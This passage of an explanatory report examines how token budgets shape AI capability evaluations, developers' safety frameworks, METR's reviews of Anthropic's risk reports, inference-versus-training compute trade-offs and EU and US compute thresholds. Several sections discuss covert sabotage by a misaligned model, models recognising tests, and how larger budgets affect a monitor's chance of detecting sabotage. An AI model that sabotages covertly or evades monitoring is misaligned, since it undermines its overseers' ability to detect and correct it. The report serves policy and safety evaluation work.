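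When runs are capped at 5 million tokens, no statistical method can determine whether an unfinished run needed 8 million or would never have succeeded. Testers can learn more from partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in The Last Ones. *Hinted Scaling Laws* gets similar information by giving models hints, so that they sometimes succeed at tasks they can't yet solve alone. Accounting for the amount of help improved predictions of benchmark accuracy. The method predicts other models' scores, though, and nobody has shown that it can predict how the same model would do with more tokens.

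A less ambitious way to save money is to stop repeating a task once its result is clear. If a model solves a task in all of its first few runs, another ten runs add little information. AISI recommends repeating only the tasks whose results are still uncertain, which leaves more of the budget for hard and expensive tasks.

### What a test report should contain

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish scores across a range of budgets instead of one number, and Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, makes the same proposal. The curve should also come with a measure of whether it was still rising at the end. The paper uses

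slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

which gives the gain in points per tenfold increase. Imagine a model that scores 40.2% with 5 million tokens and 42% with 10 million. The slope is 1.8 / 0.301, or about six points. A report that gave only the 42% would leave out the fact that the model was still improving at a considerable rate.

Readers also need to know how the tester made the curve. METR distinguishes between cutting one long run short at several points and starting separate runs with different budgets. The two methods give the same curve only if the agent behaves the same way whatever budget it expects. A person with a week to finish a job plans differently from one with a day, and METR suggests telling both people and models their budget and how they will be scored. Cutting runs short needs fewer runs, and Kassianik and colleagues prefer it for comparing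 budgets because the model and its actions stay the same. But it can't measure performance beyond the original limit. Their DeepSeek V4 Pro runs on a set of hacking tasks showed almost no gain from a larger budget, and they warn against reading this as a plateau because those runs had a low cap.

More time can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on what information the agent has. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) describes a task in which agents estimate redshift, which is used to work out how far away galaxies are. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. With no extra information, more time lowered the score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because agents pursued a wrong approach further. When agents knew more about the interface they had to use, more time raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With full instructions,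 every run matched the reference result and extra time made no difference.

So the description of the test should cover the agent software, the reasoning effort, the instructions, what counts towards the token limit, how many answers the model may submit, what feedback it gets and which answer is scored. It should also say how many runs there were and why they ended. If most ran out of tokens, the tester should try a bigger budget, but if most ended with the model repeating itself, a different setup might be more useful. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test, the point at which more tokens no longer let a model complete new tasks.

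Few published results give this much detail. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources for the limits used on the seven benchmarks. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 77% gave no time limit, and 46% did not specify how many answers the model could submit.

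## Test budgets in developers' safety frameworks

An unstated token budget matters most when a developer uses the test result to decide whether a model is safe to release or to use internally. The large developers have written rules for these decisions, called safety frameworks or frontier safety policies. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. A framework describes levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help people with basic training make a biological weapon, and the precautions each level requires. It also needs a rule for when to test again.

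### What prompts a new assessment

Anthropic used to tie this rule to training. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that from October 2024 the company assessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated post-training enhancements. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase. Letting the finished model use 25 times as many tokens leaves effective compute unchanged, so only the six-month limit would have led Anthropic to reassess it.

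Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, in force since July 2026, has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Between reports, it analyses a single model if it releases one that it judges significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those models do. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

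Neither situation clearly covers a model that Anthropic has already analysed and that turns out to do much better with more tokens, because there is no new release and the model would be compared with itself. A broader reading would compare the new finding with the risk Anthropic had previously described, and the 30-day rule would then apply to internal models. Under the literal reading, Anthropic could wait up to six months to report the finding in its next Risk Report.

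OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for assessing every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do (even if only OpenAI uses them), and updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as adding major features, if they mean the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. A new setting that let a model work for 25 times as long could qualify, but OpenAI decides whether it does.

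In its framework, OpenAI also tells testers to use the most capable system settings and the best available scaffolds, and treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on ability. That is a good principle, but the framework doesn't specify a token budget. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework for including almost nothing about the tests themselves and leaving readers to look for them in the system cards.

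Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra precautions. Early-warning evaluations are meant to show when a model is approaching one. Version 3.0, from September 2025, called for an assessment when Google first released a new frontier model and again if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added tracked capability levels in some fields. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with limited outside accountability.

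| Framework | What prompts an assessment | Would a larger token budget alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of enhancements | Only through the six-month limit |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A report every 3–6 months, a significantly more capable release, or a significantly riskier internal model | Not clearly, before the next report |
| OpenAI, version 2 | A frontier release, a major new agent, a significant change in deployment, or an unexpectedly large gain | Possibly, if OpenAI offers the larger budget as a major new feature |
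| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A first release, or a later version with materially better performance | Probably not, if the model is the same version |

The change from compute to capability as the trigger for a fuller assessment has a drawback. A developer knows how much compute it has used before it runs any tests, but it has to run tests to know whether a model is "significantly more capable". If those tests stop at a small compute budget, they may miss the gain that would have prompted the fuller assessment.

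Customers can also use more compute without any decision by the developer. Someone who runs a model a thousand times on one problem is using an existing product under its existing terms, so the developer has no new deployment to assess. Only tests that had already used that much compute would show what the customer could achieve.

### A threshold with a price in it

One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, takes into account the cost of running a model. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)".

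Suppose the research staff cost $1 billion a year and a model could do all their work with $8 billion of inference. The ratio is 8, so this condition is not met. If the price of inference halves, the ratio falls to 4 and the condition is met, although nobody has changed the weights. A test of this threshold therefore needs to record both what the model can do and how much the inference costs, and Anthropic would have to repeat the calculation whenever prices fall.

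The cost limit is reasonable for work that a company has to pay for every day, but it could exclude a short, expensive effort that still matters. Anthropic partly covers such efforts with an alternative condition that has no cost limit, which is met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. Growth that fast would be a sign that the change has already begun or is clearly on its way, so this condition gives less warning than a test of what the model could do with a larger budget.

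### One model, two decisions

AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, shows how the budget can change a decision. Suppose the test measures whether a model can sabotage software without anyone noticing, and Anthropic treats 20% as the level of concern. (The real policy gives no such number. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.)

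| What Anthropic tests | Score | What follows under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens only | 5% | The safety argument can rest mainly on the model's limited ability |
| 50 million tokens before the Risk Report | 30% | The argument also needs monitoring, restrictions on access, and evidence that the model is not inclined to sabotage |
| 2 million for the report, 50 million two months later | 5%, then 30% | The published argument no longer holds, but a correction could wait up to four more months |

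If the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget, the model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens (2 million × 25^0.6). Any test with a lower cap would place the model below the 20% threshold.

A score of 30% would not require Anthropic to withdraw the model, because the precautions for this threshold are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic expects to follow but does not guarantee. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and Anthropic has to explain in the Risk Report why the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's framework is stricter on this point. A model that reaches its "High" level in biology, for instance, needs safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient before release. The choice between a test budget of 2 million tokens and one of 50 million could therefore determine whether OpenAI releases the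 model with those safeguards or without them.

Outsiders would have trouble spotting the difference. Version 3.4 requires a Risk Report to describe the evaluations and their results, but does not specifically require it to state the token budget, the number of attempts or the effort setting, so a report could give the 5% score without them and still comply.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N sampling or chain-of-thought prompting. It thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it had started tracking such gaps systematically.

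### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

How well a developer measures ability matters more when its other safety arguments are weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models as of 15 July, including one that only Anthropic could use. Its case on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful goals of its own, begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists reasons this could be wrong, such as the models having stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes or recognising tests more often than it thinks.

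Three METR researchers assessed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

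If the argument that a model poses low risk rests mainly on its limited ability, a gain in ability at run time weakens that argument, even if the model, safeguards and monitoring stay the same. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not independently test the models at larger budgets. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions while Anthropic was checking the text.

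A larger token budget could make covert sabotage easier or harder. A longer run gives a model more chances to find a weakness, but it also leaves more actions and written reasoning for a monitor to notice. Whether the danger rises or falls with the budget would depend on the quality of the monitoring, which METR's reviewers trusted less than the public evidence would suggest. A useful test would therefore measure both successful sabotage and detection at several budgets.

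Earlier in the year, METR had raised a related problem with how Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model already scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. Its own evaluations had found that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of them.

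When a model already scores near the maximum on a test, a larger budget can barely raise its score. Testers then need harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so the budget becomes a problem again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

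By November, METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. This may make it harder to get evidence from public use, which had reassured METR about Opus 4.6. The public-release trigger never applies to a model that stays inside the company. Outsiders then depend on Anthropic itself to find that the model poses greater risks, and on the budget it used to look for them.

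### Reasons for a small budget

At the budgets AISI uses, saving compute is a weak reason to limit a test, though it is the most obvious one. Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1% of compute for elicitation, a figure the company dropped in 2024. If that meant 1% of training compute, a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have had about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for testing. At 74 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for about 450 billion tokens, or 9,000 runs of 50 million tokens each. Five attempts at each of AISI's 71 hacking tasks would take only 355 runs.

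Staff time is a better reason to limit test budgets. Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, and it extended the interval to six months partly to avoid rushed elicitation. Runs that last for days also take up time before a release. These constraints justify reserving the largest budgets for the few tasks that could change a decision, but not using a small budget for every task.

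Testers may also keep an old budget to compare a new model with earlier ones. They can make the same comparison while running the new model on a larger budget, if they also record its score at the old one. A comparison made only at the old budget could understate recent progress, as it did in AISI's hacking tests.

Realistic use is a stronger argument, provided the budget fits the threat. Since 2024 Anthropic has said it aims to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. For its threshold on novel biological and chemical weapons, the adversary is a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars. Such a team would spend much of that money on laboratories and staff, but it could easily afford more than the $85 AISI paid for a run at The Last Ones. For sabotage by a misaligned model, the developer pays for the compute, so the realistic budget is whatever the company gives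 its own agents. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on the HAWK attack alone.

A developer could instead keep the test budget small and leave a safety margin by acting well before the score reaches the level of concern. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. The company later admitted that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists possible sudden changes with scale as one of the limits of its misalignment case.

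The imaginary sabotage test shows how large a margin might have to be. Raising the budget from 2 million to 50 million tokens added 25 percentage points to the score, which is more than the 20% level of concern itself. A similar model could score 0% on the small test and still exceed 20% on the large one, so no warning level on the small test would be low enough to catch it. Testers could set a useful margin only after running some models at the larger budget to learn how much the score tends to rise.

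## Can extra inference replace training compute?

A training-compute threshold makes sense only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, argued in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that extra inference could break this link. If a developer can match a larger model's performance by running a smaller one for longer, training compute no longer shows how capable a model is in use.

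Ord offered a rule of thumb, counted in orders of magnitude:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Ten times the inference compute is therefore equivalent to about five times the pre-training compute (10^0.7). Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times its usual inference compute. That increase of four orders of magnitude in inference is equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude in training, so the model should perform like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

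The 0.7 comes from a range of 0.5 to 1 in earlier studies. Over several orders of magnitude, the choice of rate matters a lot. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the rule gives these equivalents in training compute:

| Increase in inference | Rate of 0.5 | Rate of 0.7 | Rate of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| 100 times | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 1,000 times | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 10^27 |
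| 10,000 times | 10^26 | 6.3 × 10^26 | 10^28 |

In October 2025, Ord dropped the formula from *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). In the new version, Ord writes that using ten times as much inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute, and that the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. Ord kept the example of the 10^24 FLOP model, which requires the trade to continue for four orders of magnitude.

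### Where the exchange rate comes from

One of Ord's two sources, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), studies Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 small neural networks to play it, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero program. Before each move, a network searches a tree of possible moves and replies. Jones could make a trained network stronger without changing its weights by letting it search a bigger tree, from 1 position up to 512.

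On the largest board, ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the search. One order of magnitude of inference compute was therefore worth 1/log₁₀ 15 = 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute. Each frozen network's strength followed an S-shaped curve as the search grew, so the trade worked well only in the middle of the curve. The measurement is clean because the experiment compared frozen networks directly, but Jones's longest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, ten million times less than the training compute of the model in Ord's example.

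The other source is a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, which covered several techniques. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their estimates of how far each trade can go. These are the three that work on a finished model:

| Technique | Most training compute saved | Extra inference needed | Orders of training per order of inference |
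|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40 times | 40 times | 1.0 |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 0.5 |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 10 times | 28 times | 0.7 |

None of these techniques alone matches Ord's example, in which 10,000 times the inference compute replaces 1,000 times the training compute. If answers are easy to check, 10,000 times the inference would make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with about 10^26, assuming the rate of exchange stays constant. If answers are hard to check, extra inference stops helping once the model performs like one trained with about 10^25 FLOP. However, developers can often combine techniques to go further. The study also gave no figure for chain of thought, which reasoning models later relied on most, so the limits it found may not apply to those models.

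### The August 2026 test

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for the same tradeoff between training and inference compute in recent language models. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the amount of training compute in Ord's example.

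Ruiloba Portilla took the scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and the training compute from Epoch AI's database. He used four benchmarks: GPQA, the 2025 AIME competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, he grouped the models by training compute and divided their runs into eight bands by number of output tokens. He then averaged the ten best scores in each band to get a curve for each group.

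On GPQA, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens for the same score. Ruiloba Portilla reports that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires increasing inference compute by about 1.4 orders. Each order of magnitude of extra inference therefore replaces about 0.7 orders of training compute, which is the same exchange rate as Ord's.

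However, the token counts don't quite support the 1.4. The counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude of inference would be worth about 0.86 orders of magnitude of training. That is close to Jones's result for Hex and still within Ord's range.

Ruiloba Portilla and Ord therefore roughly agree on the rate, but disagree about how far a developer can keep replacing training compute with inference at that rate. For models released in each half-year, scores leveled off as the number of tokens grew, and the runs with the most tokens usually didn't score highest. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training compute still limits what a model can do, which weakens Ord's example. But the number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, which supports Ord's argument that developers are learning to use more tokens before scores plateau.

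### Different models on one curve

The test's main weakness is that each curve joins the scores of different models. Suppose one model scores 80% with 1 million tokens, and a less efficient model scores 80% with 10 million. The line between them is flat, even if both models would improve with more tokens. These plateaus therefore don't show where any single frozen model stops improving. The 100% ceiling on each benchmark also flattens the curves, regardless of how the models would do on harder tasks.

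The exchange rate has the same problem. The models in the two groups differ in more than training compute, and a recent small model may have had better reasoning training than an older large one. Companies also rarely publish their training compute, so many of the figures are estimates. If the two groups' training compute differed by a factor of 3 instead of 10, cutting training compute by one order of magnitude would require 2.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. If it differed by a factor of 30, the same cut would require 0.8 orders of magnitude more.

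Token counts can overstate how much extra inference compute is needed to replace training compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Under a standard rule for efficient training, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many weights. Generating fourteen times as many tokens with the smaller model would then take only four to five times as much compute.

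Part of Ruiloba Portilla's analysis compares two frozen models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each run at low and high reasoning effort. OpenAI released them at the same time, and the larger one took about nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but which model gained more from extra tokens depended on the benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service.

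Extra thinking therefore helped the smaller model catch up on tau2-bench but left it further behind on SciCode. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks. This suggests that inference replaces training best on easier tasks, as Ruiloba Portilla says in the summary. But Ruiloba Portilla later writes that the substitution is most effective on harder, longer tasks, because larger models gain more per token there. That reason supports the opposite conclusion, since a small model that gains less from each token can't catch up by using more of them.

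Other evidence supports the version of this claim in the summary. With extra inference, Snell and colleagues' small model beat one 14 times larger on easy and medium mathematics questions but generally lost on the hardest. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a mathematical study of a simple model that chooses among several candidate answers, found that extra inference was a better use of compute than extra training when the task was easy enough and the system could judge answers well. The advantage shrank as tasks got harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), which studies another simple model, found that training can increase the gain from each further attempt. As long as training is still increasing that gain, it is best to put more compute into training first.

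### Repeated attempts and smaller models

Ruiloba Portilla's test left out repeated attempts, which had the widest range in Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates. Someone who can check answers automatically could run a model thousands of times on one problem, and the test's curves would not show the result.

A developer who expects to use many attempts can also train a model for that purpose.

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best model size when the training and inference budgets are both fixed. By the 2N rule, an inference budget of C FLOP per token gives a model with N weights

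k = C / 2N

attempts. With 140 billion FLOP per token, a developer can run a 70-billion-weight model once or a 1-billion-weight model 70 times.

Researchers fitted formulas to 106 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than under the Chinchilla rule, the standard advice of about 20 training tokens per weight. They then trained some of these smaller models, which did better than the standard ones at the same inference budget. All the models had under a billion weights, so the result may not hold for frontier models. It also may not hold for tasks without a checker, because a model was counted as successful if at least one of its attempts was right.

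If it does hold, two models with the same training compute could perform very differently when given many attempts. Developers are already moving toward smaller models trained on more data. Ruiloba Portilla found that model size relative to the Chinchilla rule has fallen by about half every 15 months. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active weight, 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

### How far one model can go

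Ord's main evidence that the trade can continue for four orders of magnitude is that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, but those are different models with different training. The two o3 runs on ARC-AGI that used the same weights differed by a factor of 172, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* also puts the trade's useful range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases. Ord's example is possible, but nobody has shown that extra inference can improve a single language model as much as three orders of magnitude more training compute would across a wide range of tasks.

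The trade-off between inference and training compute could matter for regulation even if it held over a much shorter range. At Ord's rate, a 10^24 FLOP model needs about 27 times its usual inference to perform like a 10^25 FLOP model, the EU's threshold. If performance plateaued at 100 times the usual inference, that would rule out Ord's 10^27 FLOP figure but not this smaller gain.

Whether anyone would replace training compute with extra inference depends on how much they plan to use the model. Ord gives the example of a GPT-4-level model that was trained on 10 trillion tokens and writes 1,000 tokens per answer. By his rough arithmetic, inference will have used more compute than training after about 10 billion answers. If each answer takes 10,000 times as many tokens, that happens after about 1 million answers.

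A company with many customers therefore has good reason to train a better model instead. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training replaces ten times the inference, the developer can use 10 units on each and get the same performance with 20 units instead of 101. If each order of magnitude of training replaced 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference, the most efficient split would be about 58% training and 42% inference. An attacker with one important problem has the opposite incentive, because even a very long inference run uses far less compute than training a larger model.

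### DeepSeek-R1

In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi concludes that training compute no longer reliably predicts what a model can do once deployed, citing DeepSeek's R1 as an example. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, but R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

The comparison is limited evidence that inference can replace training. Both models reason at length before answering, so longer reasoning alone can't explain how R1 caught up with o1. OpenAI also hasn't published o1's training compute, so o1 may itself be below the threshold.

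Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it was built on, would be more useful, but it would not isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because DeepSeek also gave R1 further training. Isolating that effect would require running R1 itself with short and long reasoning.

Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning training and longer thinking each match the gain from tripling training compute. On those figures, reasoning training would lift V3 from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to the equivalent of about 10^25, and longer thinking would then lift it to about 3.3 × 10^25. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that reasoning training could account for a large part of R1's improvement while adding little to its training compute.

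In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes most of a reasoning model's gain on one benchmark to longer thinking. Reinforcement learning added roughly 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, but in Ord's example it let the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. That 1% would barely count toward a training-compute threshold, even though the longer reasoning depends on it.

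Ord also compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much compute for inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often seems cheaper for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. But it considers Ord's figure of 10,000 uncertain because it rests on few data points and reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since. It also points out that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many of METR's, that no amount of inference could achieve before. For those tasks, there is no exchange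 rate between inference and training compute.

### Using inference to train the next model

Developers can also use inference compute to produce training data. They run a model for a long time to get better answers than it usually gives, then train a new model to produce those answers directly. Ord calls the first step amplification and the second distillation. Repeating the two steps could make each model better than the last.

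The best example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It began with a network that knew nothing about the game. As Ord describes it, each round had three steps:

1. Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other, using a search that called the network thousands of times before each move.
2. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves that the search had chosen and who had won.
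3. The improved network then guided the search in the next round of games.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds. With search, its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

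Those last two ratings illustrate both uses of inference. Search added 2,130 points to a frozen network, so the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. The network could play at a professional level without search only because earlier rounds had trained it on search results. That gain required retraining, since it came from changing the weights, but users of the finished network didn't have to repeat the search to benefit from it.

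A language-model developer could do the same with long chains of thought. This should work best where a program can check the answers. Go has a definite winner and an endless supply of new games, which most uses of language lack. Ord noted in October 2025 that no one had yet seen AI companies make the repeated cycle work for language models.

Developers already use single rounds of distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, which is much easier than running a cycle in which each model exceeds the last. Ruiloba Portilla considers this cycle, the second route, a more serious challenge to compute thresholds than the first, because models are getting smaller and inference cheaper, which would make the cycle affordable. But companies also want small, cheap models for their customers, so these trends are not evidence that anyone is running the cycle.

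Generating training data with a model can take more compute than training on it. Suppose a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 generates 10 trillion tokens of solutions, and a checker keeps the best tenth. Generating the solutions takes about 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training a model of the same size on the remaining trillion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^23. Inference therefore accounts for more than three quarters of the compute, and whether that inference counts towards a training-compute threshold depends on the wording of the rule.

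### Falling inference prices

Cheaper inference makes both routes more affordable. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined benchmark results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For the most cost-effective models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Ruiloba Portilla estimated a factor of 73 per year, but that estimate is much less stable. A different averaging method gave 32,000, and leaving out one group of models brought that down to 27.

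If prices kept falling at the slower rate, a project like the $100,000 HAWK attack would cost between $1,000 and $4,000 two years later. At that rate, inference that now costs 10,000 times as much as an ordinary answer would fall to today's ordinary price in about four to six years.

Much of this fall comes from better models, however. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. These are different models, so this doesn't mean that o4-mini itself had become three times cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to algorithmic progress, which includes better training data and distillation as well as more efficient ways of running models. Someone who keeps using the same weights would get only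 part of the benefit.

Token prices and the cost of computing can move in opposite directions. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by October one index of token prices had fallen 54% from its May peak, to under $1 per million tokens. The reasons included price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, customers switching to cheaper open models, and agents rereading stored text at a discount. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported in November that the price of renting AI chips had meanwhile risen. A customer who buys tokens from OpenAI benefits from the price cuts, but someone who rents chips to run an open model for longer may have to pay more.

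Matching the performance of older models has become cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. When they held cost constant, scores on GPQA improved only about half as fast. Part of the progress at the frontier therefore came from spending more on inference, although the higher prices also reflect larger models, which take more compute to train.

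If a frozen model gains nothing beyond 10 million tokens, running it for a billion won't help, even at a lower price. Lower prices matter more for the second route, because a developer can spend the savings on generating and checking more training data. The next model may then be able to make good use of a billion-token run.

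## What EU and US compute thresholds count

As of the end of 2026, the EU's AI Act sets its training-compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while laws in California and New York use 10^26.

The American threshold comes from an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. A threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but both states later adopted its main threshold.

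### The EU's presumption

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

Once a model's total training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The two weeks can start before training does. According to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should estimate the total before pre-training and notify if they expect to pass the threshold.

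A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Benchmark results can support its case, but safeguards can't, because a model with good safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. The guidelines set no token budget for benchmarks, so a provider could submit scores from short runs even if longer runs would show that its model matches the most advanced ones.

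The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the input and output types among the criteria. Others are benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. If long runs showed that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could match the leading models, the Commission would have grounds to designate it. But someone would have to pay for those runs first, and the provider's extra duties would begin only when the provider learned of the decision.

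The law is less clear about a model that reaches this level before the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities put a model in the systemic-risk class whatever its training compute, so such a model would seem to belong there already. However, under the guidelines, only compute triggers notification until the Commission adopts other measures. A provider that discovers the capability by running its model for longer therefore has no clear deadline for notification.

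The Commission can change the 10^25 figure or add benchmarks through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives 10^25. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

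### What goes into the EU total

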